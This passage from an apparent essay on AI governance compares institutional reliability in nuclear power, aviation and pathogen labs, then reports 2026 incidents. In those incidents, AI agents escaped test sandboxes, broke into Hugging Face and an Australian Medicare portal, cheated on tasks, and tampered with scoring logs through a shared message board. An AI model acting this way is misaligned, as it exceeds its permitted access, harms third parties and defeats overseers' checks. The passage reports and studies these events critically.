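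*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) cites undue corporate influence at the World Health Organization (WHO) during the 2009 swine flu pandemic as an example of capture. That case is disputed. Journalists found that drug companies had paid some of the experts who advised the WHO on flu, but a review committee reported in 2011 that critics had produced no direct evidence of commercial influence on the WHO's decisions. Capture is often hard to prove, because an official who has adopted the industry's point of view may make the same decision as one who honestly finds its arguments convincing.

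### Rivalry between states

Even an expert, independent national regulator has no authority over developers abroad. Strict rules may also drive domestic developers to another country, which is one reason Just Security gives for most governments' caution about regulating. Miller thought rival countries might race to build superhuman AI even if they understood that haste could destroy the world.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each of two countries values finishing first at 100, finishing second at 20, and a disaster that kills everyone at 0. The chance of disaster is 10% if both go slowly, 25% if one hurries and 40% if both do. Without a disaster, the faster country always finishes first, and at equal speed each has an even chance. The table gives one country's average result.

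| | Rival goes slowly | Rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| Go slowly | 54 | 15 |
| Go fast | 75 | 36 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by going fast, whatever its rival does, so both go fast and each gets 36, although each would have got 54 if both had gone slowly.

The dilemma depends on giving a disaster a value of 0. That value implies that a government minds losing the race four times as much as it minds going from second place to extinction. If governments valued the disaster below −140, going slowly would be better whatever the rival did, and they would not need a treaty. Miller's race therefore requires leaders who care enormously about winning or who do not believe that the danger is real. The second seems much more likely. A government that thinks haste adds only one or two percentage points of risk would probably still race, even if it greatly feared extinction.

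The wider difficulty, as *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) describes it, is that many people hold different kinds of power over AI and may have little incentive to use them for a common end. Bengio and colleagues note that agreement has its own drawbacks, including long negotiations, lost sovereignty and fewer chances for countries to try different rules and compare the results.

### Why known faults persist

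Many officials and developers can see these weaknesses, and yet the weaknesses remain. Yudkowsky offered a general explanation in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). An equilibrium in this sense is a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour, and it can last even if everyone dislikes the result. He sorts the causes of such failures into three groups:

- The people who make the decision would gain little, or even lose, by making a better one.
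- Somebody knows about the fault but cannot convince the decision-makers, who have no way to tell that person from hundreds of others demanding attention.
- Everyone would benefit from changing together, but anyone who changes alone loses.

His main example is the intravenous food that US hospitals gave to babies who could not digest milk. Its fat came from soybean oil. In one comparison he cites, 18 of 49 babies with liver damage who stayed on soybean oil died or needed a new liver, compared with 4 of 42 who received fish oil. Yet for years only one hospital, in Boston, could provide the fish oil formula, and selling it across state lines was illegal. Researchers would have gained little fame from a larger trial, most parents could not judge the chemistry, and no doctor could change the law alone. The regulator approved a fish oil product in 2018.

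The theory fits much of the AI case. A developer that skips tests because others will bear the harm belongs in the first group, a regulator that cannot tell which expert to trust in the second, and two countries in a race in the third. But the groups are so broad that almost any failure could be fitted into one of them afterwards. The theory would be more convincing if someone had used it to identify a serious mistake in advance and events had then confirmed it.

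Yudkowsky thought the Bank of Japan was such a case. In *Inadequacy and Modesty*, the book's opening chapter, he recalls deciding that the bank was creating too little money, at a cost of trillions of dollars to the economy. He relied on economists who blogged, above all Scott Sumner. A friend questioned how he could know this, since macroeconomic data are thin and predictions tend to be poor. In 2013 a new governor began creating money on a huge scale. Yudkowsky wrote that the economy, which had been shrinking, immediately grew by 2.3% after inflation.

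Barnett (2023), in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, checked the official figures. Japan's economy had not been shrinking before 2013, apart from the recession after the financial crisis. It grew by about 2% that year, but he saw no significant change in the trend. Prices jumped briefly in April 2014, almost certainly because sales tax rose, but despite the bank's 2% target there was no substantial, sustained inflation until at least 2022. Barnett concluded that the example did not support Yudkowsky's claim, but not that creating more money was wrong. Sumner replied that "trillions" seemed excessive, but that substantial evidence suggested the policy had helped for a time.

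The correction does little to weaken the claim that bad arrangements can last because nobody can change them alone. *予想に働きかける政策をゲーム理論で考える* (2023), a Japanese paper on the same policy, even suggests an equilibrium that the bank could not escape. When inflation has been stable for years, everyone expects it to stay that way and knows that everyone else does too. The bank needed to change all those expectations at once, and it failed. The mistake may therefore have been harder to fix than Yudkowsky supposed.

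His mistake about the Bank of Japan does more to weaken his claim that a well-read outsider can tell when experts are wrong. The case was one of two major anecdotes he offered for that claim, and he misread the result even after the event. Arguments about AI often rest on similar confidence in outsiders' judgment. People who consider regulators incompetent are usually outsiders too, and they may underestimate difficulties that the regulators know well.

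### Fast responses and old laws

British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol to limit the chemicals responsible. MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013) considers this a possible case of governments acting surprisingly quickly against a global danger, though it notes that people dispute whether the response was prompt. Chemists had first warned of the danger in 1974, thirteen years before the treaty. Few companies made the chemicals, and they could develop substitutes at a tolerable cost. Countries would have to give up much more to limit advanced AI.

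Regulators can also act without a new law. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority used EU rules from 2016 to order OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy and restored it about a month later, after giving users more information and more control over their data.

Dickinson thinks existing general law should be the normal way to govern new technology. People can already sue for harm, enforce contracts and prosecute crimes, whichever tool the offender used. He agrees that legislatures are slow, poorly informed and prone to capture, and concludes that they should therefore write fewer special rules for AI. Courts can apply general principles case by case, even to technologies that nobody has invented yet. *Architecture Without an Architect?* likewise finds that AI mostly changes activities for which institutions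 are already responsible.

This reply is strong for defamation, fraud and faulty products, but much weaker for the failures that worry Soares and Yudkowsky, because courts mainly act after someone has been harmed. A court can sometimes forbid a dangerous activity beforehand, but the judge would need evidence of the danger and would lack expertise just as a regulator does. The *Just Security* article argues that most laws can govern most uses of AI, but it still calls for international limits on AI that nobody could contain.

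A more basic objection is that Muehlhauser's list of failures cannot show how often institutions fail, because it omits their successes. Such a list would make any institution look unreliable. Failures such as the financial crisis and the Iraq War are also easier to remember than successes, such as a regulator closing a bank in time.

MIRI tried to choose its cases more carefully. It asked Jonah Sinick, a former researcher at the charity evaluator GiveWell, to compare past events with the arrival of AGI on six features, including how suddenly the threat appears, how little experience people have with it, and whether leaders have personal reasons to prevent it. Climate change was a poor match because its worst effects would fall on poor countries rather than on the leaders themselves. The eradication of smallpox was an impressive success, but it was also a poor match because people had known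 the disease for millennia.

The 2008 financial crisis was a closer match. It hurt many people, including powerful people who still failed to prevent it. Officials dismissed warnings about excessive borrowing, and no agency was responsible for some of the risks. Sinick called the crisis a "small but significant challenge" to the view that policy-makers will handle AI well. His conclusion carries a little more weight because he was optimistic about elites, but he drew it mainly from one book.

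Some apparent successes may also have been luck. The Cuban missile crisis ended without a nuclear war, but Sinick thought if leaders had run even a 1% risk of one, their conduct still counted against them. A few famous cases cannot show how reliable institutions are, whichever side picks them. Better evidence would come from following whole industries for decades and counting near misses and uneventful years as well as disasters.

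## The record of institutions with nuclear power, aviation and pathogens

Nuclear power plants, airlines and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens have all operated long enough for people to count their failures. People have also long debated whether human institutions can manage such hazards at all. Weinberg helped start that debate by raising doubts about his own industry, nuclear power.

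### The Faustian bargain

Weinberg first called nuclear energy a Faustian bargain in a 1971 lecture, which *Science* published the next year as *Social Institutions and Nuclear Energy*. He thought the bargain was worth making. Society would get almost limitless energy from breeder reactors, which produce more fuel than they burn, but it would have to stay vigilant and maintain lasting institutions. He compared the people who would do this work to the "military priesthood" that guards nuclear weapons.

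The vigilance is necessary because nobody can switch off radioactivity. A week after it shuts down, a large reactor still gives off about 8,500 kilowatts of heat, according to Weinberg's article *Nuclear Energy*, written in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island. If the cooling stops, the fuel can melt.

The institutions have to last because reactors will be just as radioactive in 500 years as they are today. In *Beyond the Technological Fix*, Weinberg (1978) took as his model the Dutch dikes, which dedicated professionals had maintained for about a thousand years. He admitted that nobody could guarantee such permanence, and recalled that Hitler's thousand-year Reich had collapsed in a decade. But he noticed that the cathedrals, universities and temples that had survived for centuries each belonged to a particular place, so he wanted to set aside a few sites for nuclear power forever,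 as countries set aside land for national parks.

In *The Faustian Bargain*, comments to the US Atomic Energy Commission, the economist Allen Kneese had already rejected the comparison with dikes, because the Dutch had recovered after the North Sea broke through theirs in the 1950s. (He also wrote that nobody died, but the flood of 1953 killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands.) He thought the irrigation system of ancient Persia was a better comparison, because a civilisation ended when Tamerlane destroyed it. He warned that continued success can reduce vigilance, citing the fire that killed three astronauts in the Apollo programme, which was known for its precautions. He wanted Congress to decide whether to accept the bargain, because he thought specialists had no right to decide for everyone.

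Kneese and Weinberg also disagreed about how long the institutions would have to last. Kneese cited estimates that people would have to isolate nuclear waste for at least 200,000 years. Weinberg thought 1,000 years was enough, because by then the waste would be no more hazardous than the uranium it came from. The Dutch have maintained dikes for 1,000 years, but no government has maintained anything for close to 200,000.

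A larger nuclear industry would need more reliable reactors. Weinberg, in *Outline for An Acceptable Nuclear Future*, started from an official estimate that a reactor had a 1 in 20,000 chance of melting down in any year. That risk might satisfy a company with one reactor, but a world with 10,000 reactors would have a meltdown every two years on average, and he did not think the public would accept that. He expected the first generation of US reactors to operate without a serious meltdown.

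### What Weinberg proposed and what happened

In March 1979, about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. The containment building mostly held, and Weinberg wrote that no member of the public had suffered bodily harm. But he conceded that the official estimate was probably too low, because it had not allowed for the human errors involved.

Before the 1979 accident he had already called for isolated sites, stronger security, a professional corps of operators, specialised generating companies, and owners that would outlast the radioactivity. Afterwards he added better reactor technology and public education about radiation. He was especially worried about small companies. Of the 41 US utilities with nuclear plants, 27 had only one reactor, and he doubted that they could keep the skills and memory needed to run it. He argued that staff at a site with ten reactors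 who had dealt with a mishap on one unit would be unlikely to let it happen on another. He also complained that a plant superintendent earned about a fifth of his company president's salary, whereas an airline pilot earned about half.

| Proposal | What happened in the United States |
|---|---|
| A few large, isolated sites | Most sites still have only one or two reactors, though the newest pair, in Georgia, joined two older ones |
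| Specialised generating companies | Mergers gave a few companies large fleets of reactors |
| A professional corps of operators | The industry founded a training and inspection body in 1979 |
| Heavier security | The regulator tightened its rules after the attacks of September 2001 |
| Safer reactor designs | Companies improved existing plants but built very few with new designs |
| Owners that outlast the waste | The country still has no permanent store for spent fuel, which remains mostly at the plants |

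The new body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, sends experienced staff from other companies to inspect and grade each plant. It reports the grades to chief executives in front of their peers, and the industry's insurer takes the grades into account. Companies had a strong reason to accept this, because another accident at any plant could have closed all of them.

The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Weinberg increasingly clashed with it over safety, according to Roberto and Nestor (2014), in *Alvin M. Weinberg*, and in late 1972 he learned that he would lose his post as director of Oak Ridge. Two years later Congress split the commission and gave its regulatory role to the NRC.

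The world never built the enormous nuclear industry that had worried Weinberg, so nobody knows whether institutions could have run 10,000 reactors safely. In *The future of nuclear energy*, Weinberg (1981) wrote that a major expansion would require accidents that disable a plant to become even less likely, and the public to accept remote risks to health. In his 1990s sequel to the *Science* article, he reported that US utilities had ordered no reactors since 1976 and that cheap uranium had made breeders uneconomic. The world had 426 reactors at the start of the 1990s, and it still has fewer than 450.

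### Whether serious accidents are inevitable

The sociologist Charles Perrow studied Three Mile Island for the presidential commission that investigated it. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people manage them. These systems have two properties:

- They are complex, which for Perrow means that parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot quickly understand.
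- They are tightly coupled, which means that one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in.

A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a timetable error can wait a few days to be fixed, while a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple.

At Three Mile Island, the main pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped, and closed valves blocked the backup supply. A relief valve then opened to lower the pressure and stuck open, letting cooling water escape. A light in the control room made the valve appear closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. Each fault was minor and fairly easy to understand afterwards, but the operators had to work out how they had combined within minutes.

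Perrow thought good management could not solve the problem, because complexity and tight coupling require opposite kinds of organisation. Operators need freedom to investigate a complex system, but in a tightly coupled one they must follow central instructions immediately. Adding safety devices may not help either, since every device creates new interactions. He recommended abandoning nuclear power and nuclear weapons, but keeping and improving airlines and chemical plants.

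A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, instead studied organisations that seemed to have far fewer accidents than Perrow's theory would suggest. They spent long periods with air traffic controllers, at a nuclear plant with its staff, and on US aircraft carriers. On a carrier, planes may land about a minute apart on a short, moving deck, among fuel, weapons and sailors who are often barely 20.

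The group attributed this reliability to how people worked. Leaders put safety first and paid for constant training. Several people checked the same thing, so one could catch another's mistake. Authority moved to whoever knew most about the immediate problem, and even the most junior sailor could stop a landing. The same crew followed strict rules in routine work and relied on local judgement when something went wrong, which directly answers Perrow's dilemma. Crews also rewarded people for admitting errors. When one sailor reported losing a tool on deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in, his commander diverted airborne planes to bases on land while the crew searched, and publicly commended him the next day.

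These studies are better evidence of how such organisations work than of how often they fail. The researchers chose organisations because they were already reliable, so the studies could not show whether less reliable ones did many of the same things. The organisations studied also had generous budgets and used equipment they knew well.

### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on the US military's control of nuclear weapons. The case seemed to favour the Berkeley group. The military had money, discipline and strong reasons to be careful, and no US weapon had produced an accidental nuclear explosion or started a war. Sagan reasoned that if the group was right, the archives should contain records of few near misses and plenty of evidence that commanders had learned from them.

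Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* describes many near misses with nuclear weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm for sabotage. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, which ordered nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots had started their planes when an officer drove onto the runway, flashing his lights to stop them.

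Some dangers came from the safeguards. The US Air Force kept a bomber circling near its base at Thule, Greenland, to check that the missile-warning radar there was still working. In 1968 the bomber crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. None produced a nuclear explosion. If one had, it could have destroyed the radar too, and commanders in the United States might have thought a Soviet attack had begun.

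The military also repeated mistakes. In October 1962, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile from Cuba because somebody had loaded a test tape. In 1979, exercise data at the main warning centre looked like a full-scale Soviet attack. Sagan found that commands often played down such events or blamed individuals, since an honest report could damage careers and budgets.

Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the evidence better. La Porte replied that the Berkeley group had never claimed any organisation could be free of accidents. Both theories are hard to refute, because Perrow did not say how often serious accidents would happen and the group did not say how rare they would have to be. No near miss in Sagan's book led to a nuclear explosion or a war, and historians cannot tell how much of that was due to good safeguards and how much to luck.

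The history of two navies is strong evidence that management matters to reactor safety. The US Navy says it has operated reactors for more than 7,000 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Soviet navy also put pressurised-water reactors in submarines, but one reactor's cooling system failed in 1961, and another reactor exploded during refuelling in 1985, killing ten men. Hyman Rickover ran the US programme for its first three decades. He personally interviewed its officers and had unusual authority over the companies that built its reactors.

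Even that record could not prove that a strict target had been met. With no accidents in 7,000 reactor-years, an analyst can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about one accident per 2,300 reactor-years.

### How often reactor cores have melted

The world's commercial reactors have run for a little over 20,000 reactor-years in total. Five of them have suffered severe core damage: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. The observed rate is therefore about

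5 ÷ 20,000 = 1 in 4,000 per reactor-year.

Since one tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima, it may be fairer to count accidents, which gives

3 ÷ 20,000 ≈ 1 in 6,700.

Both figures are worse than the NRC's benchmark of 1 in 10,000, but not by much. If every reactor had exactly met the benchmark, we would expect two accidents by now, with about a one-in-three chance of three or more. With so few accidents, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 2,300 to 1 in 32,000. A broader definition would add the partial meltdown at the Fermi breeder reactor near Detroit in 1966 and two accidents at Saint-Laurent in France, in 1969 and 1980, bringing the total to eight reactors, or 1 in 2,500.

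Operators may have improved. Two of the three accidents happened in roughly the first 4,000 reactor-years, and one in the 16,000 since. But if the risk had never changed, there would still be about a 10% chance of at least two of the three happening that early, so the evidence is only suggestive.

Some later failures fit Kneese's warning about success. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the cooling water. The NRC had let the company postpone the inspection that revealed the damage. In 1977, a relief valve at the same plant had stuck open and operators had cut back the cooling water, but the reactor was at low power and they recovered in time. An engineer at the manufacturer urged his company to warn its other customers, but it still had not done so 18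 months after the incident, when the same combination melted the core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The engineer had already identified the central mistake in an accident that Perrow treated as almost unavoidable.

### How flying became safer

Airlines have a much better record of passing on such warnings, though they too learned from disaster. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators found that a United crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks before. United had warned its own pilots but had no system for telling other airlines. The US government then set up a confidential reporting system and had NASA, the space agency, run it so that pilots would not have to report their mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which could punish them. The FAA also required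 airliners to carry devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground.

Four years later, a United crew became so absorbed in a landing gear problem that their plane ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon. Investigators found that the captain had not responded properly to warnings about fuel and that his crew had not been forceful enough. Airlines began training junior officers to challenge captains and captains to listen. The changes worked because investigators were independent of the airlines and published their findings, and because regulators could impose a remedy on every aircraft of the same type.

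Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torres report in *Airline safety* (2024) that accidents and attacks killed about one passenger for every 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977, and about one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. The risk fell 39-fold in around half a century, roughly halving every decade. Weinberg recalled a Swedish engineer's warning from about 1960 that, at the accident rate of the time, growing air traffic would cause several serious crashes a day by 2000. Traffic did grow as the engineer expected, but the accident rate fell faster than traffic grew.

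Even in aviation, safety oversight can fail. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 after a faulty sensor triggered software that repeatedly pushed its nose down. An FAA analysis then estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and a second one crashed in Ethiopia less than five months after the first. The two crashes killed 346 people. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67. The FAA already had records of more than 15,000 close encounters between helicopters and airliners near the airport over about three years.

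### Infections and escapes from laboratories

The record of laboratories is much harder to measure. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (2024), by Stuart Blacksell and colleagues, draws on published reports to count 309 infections among laboratory workers, eight of them fatal, and 16 escapes. Those figures are a minimum, because many countries do not require laboratories to report accidents, and a worker with a fever may never learn where it came from. Nobody knows how many hours people spend working with dangerous pathogens worldwide, so there is no way to calculate a rate like the one for airlines.

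The United States has better figures for the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, which laboratories must register to keep. From 2004 to 2010 these laboratories reported 727 possible losses or releases but only 11 infections, none of them fatal. Most mishaps did no harm, but a single escape can do a great deal. The SARS virus infected laboratory workers in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing within a year of the epidemic's end in 2003. The Beijing escape infected nine people, one of whom died. In 2019 a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, used out-of-date disinfectant and released bacteria that infected more than 10,000 people. Many virologists suspect that a laboratory or a vaccine trial started the influenza pandemic of 1977, because the virus was almost identical to strains from around 1950.

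Smallpox is the closest thing to a test of Weinberg's idea of a few permanent sites. In 1978 Janet Parker, a photographer at the University of Birmingham, died after catching the virus in a building where researchers were studying it. Governments then agreed to keep the remaining stocks in only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. Nobody is known to have caught smallpox since. But in 2014 a government scientist in Maryland found forgotten vials of the virus in a storage room, where they had probably sat unguarded since the 1950s.

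### How far the comparison with AI goes

Advanced AI has both of Perrow's properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. Developers cannot fully explain how a model reaches its decisions, and an AI agent can take hundreds of actions before a supervisor reads the first alert. AI companies also face the tension Weinberg described between "safe as possible" and "cheap as possible".

But AI lacks much of what helped reactors and airliners become safer. The pressurised-water reactor, which Roberto and Nestor trace to a note Weinberg wrote in 1944, is still the most common type of power reactor. The Boeing 737 first flew in 1967. Engineers could therefore find a fault in one decade and still use the lesson in the next. AI developers often replace their leading models within a year, and a lesson about one model may not apply to its successor.

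Airlines also had hundreds of fatal crashes to study, each of which did terrible but limited harm. They now make tens of millions of flights a year, so even rare faults show up. The nuclear industry has had only three major accidents, and analysts still cannot say with confidence whether its reactors meet their safety target. AI developers trying to prevent an unrecoverable failure would have to learn from lesser failures alone, as aircraft carrier crews and the nuclear navy do.

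Inspectors may miss a fault in a reactor or an aircraft, such as a corroded lid, but the machine does not behave differently because it is being inspected. Bacteria can evolve resistance to a disinfectant, but they cannot detect when a laboratory is testing it. Some AI models do recognise tests, so a long run of good results may be weaker evidence for a model than for a valve.

AI developers have some advantages over airlines. They can record everything a model does, rerun an incident thousands of times and correct every copy they control within hours, whereas airlines may need years to modify a fleet. If developers used these advantages well, they could learn much faster than airlines did. But a faulty update would spread just as quickly, and developers cannot correct a stolen copy.

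The total risk depends heavily on how fast institutions learn. Suppose the risk of an unrecoverable AI failure started at 1% a year and fell as quickly as the risk of flying has. It would take about 60 years to reach 1 in 10,000 a year, and the chance of a failure during that time would be about one in eight. If the risk fell ten times as fast, it would take six years, and the chance would be under 2%.

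The record shows that human institutions can achieve very high reliability. Airlines reached it for a hazard that once killed passengers 39 times as often, and the US Navy seems to have come close with reactors from the beginning. But airlines took half a century and thousands of deaths to get there, and they needed a technology that changed slowly enough for the lessons to last. The navy had a single owner, a leader who stayed for 30 years and no competitor that could take its customers while it trained its crews. Laboratories also have long experience, but their reporting is patchy and they have no common investigator, so they still cannot say how often they fail. AI governance lacks several of the conditions that helped airlines and the navy. If some AI failures are unrecoverable, it would also need something close to their reliability much sooner than airlines achieved it.

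## How companies and governments handled the AI incidents of 2026

Between April and July 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google broke into other organisations' computers during training or testing. Nobody at the companies had intended the break-ins. Airlines learned from crashes partly because independent investigators examined the crashes and published their findings, but AI developers had no such system at the time.

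The AI incidents of 2026 did little damage, so nobody can infer from them how a developer or a government would cope with a catastrophe. But they tested some ordinary abilities that governing more dangerous systems would also require, such as noticing a failure, telling the people affected and changing course.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer noticed | When it told those affected | When something changed |
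|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July | 20 July: OpenAI stops the tests |
| OpenAI's agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 15 September: Australia takes the portal offline |
| Anthropic's models enter three organisations' systems | From April | 23–24 July | 27 July, but on 30 July it was still trying to reach one of the three | 23 July: Anthropic halts its cyber tests |
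| Google's model enters three companies' systems | May | Missing | Missing | Missing |

Google confirmed its case in September. The Ukrainian site bzh.life reports in *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* that a Gemini model got into the companies' systems during a cybersecurity test in May, but doesn't say when Google noticed or whom the company told. The site calls the case the first of its kind, although Anthropic's earliest break-ins were in April.

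### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data. In July OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran them as agents in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet, and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

Many agents looked for the answers instead of doing the tasks, and while searching they left the sandbox and got into Hugging Face's systems. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, they ran code on 41 parts of the system that serves Hugging Face's datasets, downloaded four private collections of code, and obtained passwords and a limited amount of internal data. OpenAI's own customers lost nothing.

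OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop this:

- On about 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, through which agents exchanged requests and advice, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to the cyber tests and found the message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the tests.
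- On 5 July, after a second alarm, staff discovered that agents had taken control of a software service that many tests shared. They took it offline and blocked the weaknesses they knew about.
- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed the tests. A day later agents were on the internet again, and they had built a new message board.

People at OpenAI had seen most of the problem by early July. But the leaders in charge of responding to incidents, who had the authority to act, did not know about the message board or did not grasp what it meant. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) therefore treats the case as a failure of monitoring and management. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI called it a failure of alignment as much as of security. Both descriptions fit, since the agents would not have attacked anyone if they had been better aligned, and better-organised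 staff would have stopped them in June.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether any OpenAI data had been affected. On 19 July, an alarm about agents inside OpenAI's network led its staff to a store of stolen Hugging Face passwords. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the passwords, learned that it already had, and realised that the attack had come from OpenAI itself.

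OpenAI then acted fast. Within hours it removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created, and it told the public on 21 July. By 23 July staff reported shutting down everything that used the main model's family, but on 29 July they found one more version running. A company trying to contain a far more dangerous model might not have six days to find a version it had missed.

Several safeguards also depended on one software service and one password shared across many separate tests, so agents that took over the service could help agents in other tests. OpenAI concluded that it needs overlapping controls that work independently. It also ran the automatic reviewer from its commercial products on records of the attack, and found that the reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. That is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what had happened when it ran the check. OpenAI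 had left the reviewer out of the July tests, along with other safeguards used in its commercial products.

### Who investigated

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe six days of work at OpenAI's offices. About 1,200 agents, each in its own sandbox, had used the message board. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents found a way to cheat on every task within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with its logs.

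OpenAI could not have learned nearly this much by counting the damage. The investigators also stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. But Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the sighting in May, the decision in June to let the tests continue, the repairs of 5 July and OpenAI's later discovery of its own role. The public has to rely on OpenAI's own account of how its managers made decisions at those points.

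The limit can reasonably be defended, since the researchers had come to explain why the agents behaved as they did, and a week of records from 1,200 agents was plenty for three people. But air crash investigators examine the airline's maintenance decisions as well as the last minutes of the flight, over a period that the airline does not choose.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, with access to training data and permission to run the models. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results.

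### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had reached the internet during tests and gained access to three organisations' real systems. It later traced the internet access to a misconfigured test environment run by another company. The security firm Rescana reports that the models treated everything they could reach as part of the exercise.

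The damage included stolen passwords and a malicious software package that one model had published. The package ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). Two of the three organisations had not noticed anything, State of AI reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests*.

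Once Anthropic started looking, it took a day to confirm the incidents and three more to send out warnings, but by then it had held the earliest records for about three months. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken in, or about one in 23,500.

Checking 1,000 of those runs at random would have given about a 4% chance of finding at least one of the six. A 95% chance would have required checking about 55,000. People cannot routinely read that many transcripts, so a developer would need software that reads all of them. Anthropic could evidently run such a search in July, and presumably could have done so in May.

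In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic notes that the UK government's AI Security Institute reported an incident of its own on 4 August. The institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a cyber test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

### Twelve weeks to tell Australia

The break-in at the Medicare portal came before the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI did not tell Australia about it until September. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the portal provides statistics on it, mainly to researchers. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending requested information from the portal and was refused. It got in anyway and read some of the portal's program files and settings. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent obtained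 aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records.

Human hackers have caused far worse breaches in Australia than the OpenAI agent did. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists a breach in 2022 that exposed data on 9.5 million customers of the phone company Optus, and another that exposed data on 9.7 million people at the health insurer Medibank. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact of the AI incident "relatively minor".

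Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a day-by-day account of what happened next, based on documents the government released on 23 November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. OpenAI then waited 29 days before emailing Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. It sent the email to a public address for security tips, even though Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week earlier.

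The government was not especially quick either. Nobody at Services Australia noticed the email for almost 36 hours, and the agency took the portal offline five days after the email arrived. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the incident only after nine days. By then one of the minister's staff was suggesting that the agency contact the institute, "as we will get asked when they were advised". Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later criticised OpenAI's delay, but the agency's security chief had planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement, which would have given the government some control over when the public found out.

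OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, explained the delay to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more facts before contacting anyone, but had since learned that it is better to give a warning with partial information. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

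This admission supports both sides of the argument about institutions. OpenAI reported something embarrassing that nobody else knew, as a responsible company should. But the government had not detected the break-in and learned of it only because the company chose to report it. The Czech magazine Computertrends notes that companies are still free to decide whether to disclose such incidents (*Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*).

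OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. It was spending over $500,000 a day on a search of its old records. That search goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). In July the public knew of one victim. The count rose because of the search, so the number of incidents a developer discloses depends as much on how hard it has looked as on how its models behave.

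### Pauses and a shelved release

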